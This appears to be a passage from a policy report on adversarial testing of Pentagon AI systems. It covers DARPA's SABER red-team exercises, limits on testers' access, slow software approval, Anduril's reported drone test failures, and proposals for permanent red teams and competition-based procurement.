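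Ender's Foundry is the Pentagon's programme to improve its simulations with AI. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the programme is one of seven priority projects that were due to hold first demonstrations in July 2026, but the department missed that deadline and has said nothing about their status.

#### Whether a combined testing ground now exists

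DARPA told SABER's bidders in March 2025 that the Defense Department had no test range where an AI red team could combine physical, cyber and digital attacks. A missile range may have room for jamming but no copy of the computers that retrain the missile's model. Those computers are available on a cyber range, which has no aircraft or missiles.

SABER has probably changed this, at least temporarily. DARPA planned to hold SABER's exercises on the east and west coasts, with a shared network and equipment for developing and running AI at each site. If the exercises have kept to schedule, such a test ground has existed for about a week at a time since mid-2026. The department does not appear to have announced a permanent one. Congress has ordered it to set up AI "sandboxes", separate computing environments for experiments, but these would provide only the digital part of a test ground.

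### What testers may see and imitate

A red team can have skilled people and a good range but still know too little about the system it attacks. Before SABER's exercises, the red team receives general information and may get a substitute system to practise on. During the exercises, it can learn from its results, but DARPA says there is no "back-and-forth with the Blue Team".

Testing without the developer's help is realistic, since an enemy wouldn't have it either, but the red team has only days to learn what an enemy could study for years. If an attack fails, the red team may not find out whether the model resisted it or a loose connection kept it from reaching the model. A cooperative search for vulnerabilities beforehand, as in the Pentagon's cybersecurity tests, would help distinguish the two. SABER's varied levels of access are a partial substitute for such a search.

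Secrecy also limits the attacks. DARPA excluded techniques classified above SECRET from the programme, so the red team can't use the most closely guarded American methods. An enemy may have discovered some of the same methods independently, and SABER doesn't test whether the vehicles can resist them.

Suppliers restrict access for commercial reasons. A company that sells access to a model but keeps it on its own computers can limit testers to sending questions and reading the answers. That rules out white-box attacks and may rule out some of the more efficient ways of estimating rare failures. If the supplier can update the model without telling the testers, they may not know which version they tested. A department that wants fuller access has to negotiate it before it buys, while it can still choose another supplier.

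On 1 May 2026, after its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared to supply its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Having more suppliers gives the department more bargaining power over access, but also more models to examine. Kane and Chaudhry argue that it has not added the staff or infrastructure to evaluate them.

Test data can be just as hard to get. Testers need their own data, but each service labels and stores its data differently. Courtney (2026), a Navy lieutenant, points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that a service borrowing another's model may have to reformat its own data before testing can start. Hegseth's order ended the operational test office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit that managed its test data, and staff told GAO that they lost access to the data for about two months. They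 also had less access to the secure rooms for work on classified programmes.

By 31 July 2026 the office had also removed all of its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to Senator Warren's office. The public had few other ways to learn that a specific weapon had failed a cyber test.

Testers know least about the enemy's AI. An intelligence service can photograph a new drone from a satellite, but the image doesn't show how the drone's software chooses targets or reacts when it loses contact. Testers can learn more from a captured drone, until the enemy updates the software. The "enemy AI" in a test is therefore often a friendly system with a guess about enemy tactics built in. Testers can reduce the damage from a bad guess by using several opponents that behave very differently. They can also start with what is physically possible for any enemy, such as jamming a frequency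 or covering a truck, and use intelligence as a guide to what is likely.

### A week of testing and a new model every month

A nine-month SABER exercise includes four experiments, each lasting at least seven days. If the vehicle received a new model every month, as the 30-day rule for adopting commercial models could allow elsewhere, the red team would never test at least five of the nine versions. Setting up the equipment, waiting for the weather and repeating attacks with unclear results also take up part of the seven days.

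Approval takes longer than testing. According to Courtney, all three services he studied routinely take three to six months, or more, to authorise software for their networks. If a new version of a model were released every month, a version that took six months to approve would be six versions out of date when it entered service. The board that can waive requirements could shorten the wait, but Courtney objects that it deals with obstacles one at a time and doesn't create a standard route to approval.

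Part of the delay comes from repeated testing, because each service decides for itself which adversarial tests are necessary and how much evidence is enough, and none has to accept another's results. In Courtney's example, the Navy would have to evaluate an Air Force engine-monitoring model from scratch before using it on ship turbines. Some repetition is worthwhile, because salt air and a different engine could affect the model. But the Navy shouldn't need to repeat a test attack on the model's software if neither the software nor its connections have changed.

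When testers find a flaw, someone has to pay to fix it. Under a fixed-price contract, the company pays for any work needed to meet the agreed requirements, so it has a reason to argue that the red team's attack was unrealistic or outside the contract. If the government pays for the engineers' time, the company has less reason to object, but the programme manager has to find the money and may prefer a gentler test. Setting money aside before the test, solely for repairs, would weaken both incentives.

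The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy creates an incentive to use AI in exercises, but not to attack it. Under the strategy, officials will review the funding of exercises that don't meaningfully include AI or autonomous systems. An exercise with an AI planner would meet that condition whether or not a red team tried to mislead the planner. President Trump's June memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum didn't assign the work to an office or direct any funding to it.

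### Anduril's failed tests

The American company Anduril develops many of its weapons with its own money and then sells them to the government, so it pays much of the cost of early failures. In November 2025, two news organisations reported a series of such failures.

Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* described an Air Force test at Eglin that month in which an Altius drone fell 8,000 feet to the ground after an aircraft released it. A second Altius spiralled down soon afterwards. Earlier that year, a Ghost X had spun out of control near soldiers during an exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it later fixed.

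The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) described an incident in May in which more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's Lattice software stopped automatically because they weren't following their instructions, as The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises. Crews towed the boats through the night and finished at nine the next morning. The passage quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* adds that the Navy considered the exercise safely handled. But four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software.

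Anduril replied that finding failures is the purpose of testing, in a statement quoted in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company says it runs thousands of tests a year, with more than 200 engineers at six sites, and that reporters picked out a few bad days. In one Altius trial, routine checks revealed that a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers paused the demonstration and fixed the fault, and the drone flew two days later. In *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025), Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said established rivals were "fighting dirty".

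The launch tube fault supports the company's case. A company that never reported a failed test would probably not be testing hard enough, and here testers found the fault, nobody was hurt, and the next flight worked.

The argument is much weaker for the original Ghost. Early in the war, Anduril sent about 40 of the drones to Ukraine, where Ukrainian soldiers discovered in combat that they struggled against Russian electronic warfare. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Anduril says that everyone had trouble with jamming at first. It also says that the Ghost X, delivered in December 2023, fixed the problems and later met new standards in American government tests of electronic warfare. If so, a harder jamming test before delivery might have found at least some of those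 problems.

Neither side has published the figures needed to establish how reliable the drones are. Reuters couldn't determine how many Altius flights had failed. Anduril said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but didn't give the results. It also said that an Army brigade with the Ghost X performed "300 percent more effectively" against its opponents in an exercise, but that figure means little without knowing what the brigade measured. Apart from the jamming in Ukraine, the reported failures seem to have been ordinary faults, with no enemy involved. They show that the drones need a lot of basic reliability work before an adversarial test can reveal anything about the AI.

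Failures also don't necessarily affect sales. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced a purchase of Altius drones worth up to $50 million. Officials had presumably agreed to it earlier, and one crash wouldn't be a good reason to cancel it. But a company learns from such cases whether test results matter to its customer.

### Permanent red teams, shared tools and continuous testing

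Most proposed remedies would make adversarial testing a permanent activity. A permanent AI red team could keep its clearances, equipment and experience between projects. SABER is meant to produce a model for such a team and a toolkit that others can use.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes giving the job of red-teaming to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, part of the Chief Digital and AI Office. Its staff would understand AI and could see classified assessments of the enemy, which a supplier's own testers often can't. But the same office is responsible for getting new commercial models into use within 30 days, so a red team that found a serious flaw would make its own leaders miss that deadline. The operational test office is more independent, since its director reports to the Secretary of Defense and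 to Congress, but it would need many more people.

Shared tools would save each programme from building its own. The Federation of American Scientists also wants a central store of benchmarks and results. Small Wars Journal reports that data from dozens of counter-drone exercises are kept in separate places, where nobody can compare them, so even a common format for recording what the attackers did would help. To stop suppliers from training on the tests, the department could publish the format and a sample of the attacks, and keep the rest for its own testers.

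Continuous testing after a system enters service would address the gap in monitoring that GAO's survey found. There is no agreed interval between tests. If testers attack a system on the first of each month, a weakness that appears at a random time will exist for about 15 days on average before the next test, which may still miss it. It makes sense to test after every known change too, and keep the monthly test for changes that nobody noticed. Repeated testing costs money every year, so it is easier to cut than a single test before purchase.

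### Letting competitions decide which systems grow

Project Agincourt plans to choose systems by their results in competitions, exercises and combat, which would tie funding directly to those results. MeriTalk reports that commanders in different regions could choose different mixes of systems.

The project is moving quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the President a nominee to lead the new command. Project staff are to discuss its purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The project's October letter did not give a date for starting operational tests.

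Paying for performance would give companies a strong reason to repair what a red team finds. It would also give the armed services a common basis for choosing, which the Alaska project lacked. But a competition among many systems tends to overstate the winner's ability. Suppose 20 drones each fly 10 missions, and each has a true success rate of 50%. The chance that at least one succeeds in 8 or more missions by luck alone is about 67%. A commander who bought that drone for its 80% record would get one that still succeeds only about half the time. Flying the winner again and judging it only on the new missions would correct for this, and would cost little compared with a large order.

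The second round should also have a different opponent. Companies prepare for an opponent they know, as the entrants in the CAGE challenges did for their scripted attackers. A separate red team could spend the weeks after the competition studying the winner and then attack it, before the Pentagon orders thousands. Regional commanders would also need attacks suited to their own regions, because a drone that finds ships in the Pacific may not find trucks under trees in Europe.

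Combat results also need careful interpretation. Units may send a new drone on easy missions first, and if it disappears, they can't learn from it whether the enemy jammed it, deceived it or shot it down. To learn from combat, the new command would have to record failed missions, including those commanders called off because they didn't trust the system, as carefully as successful ones.
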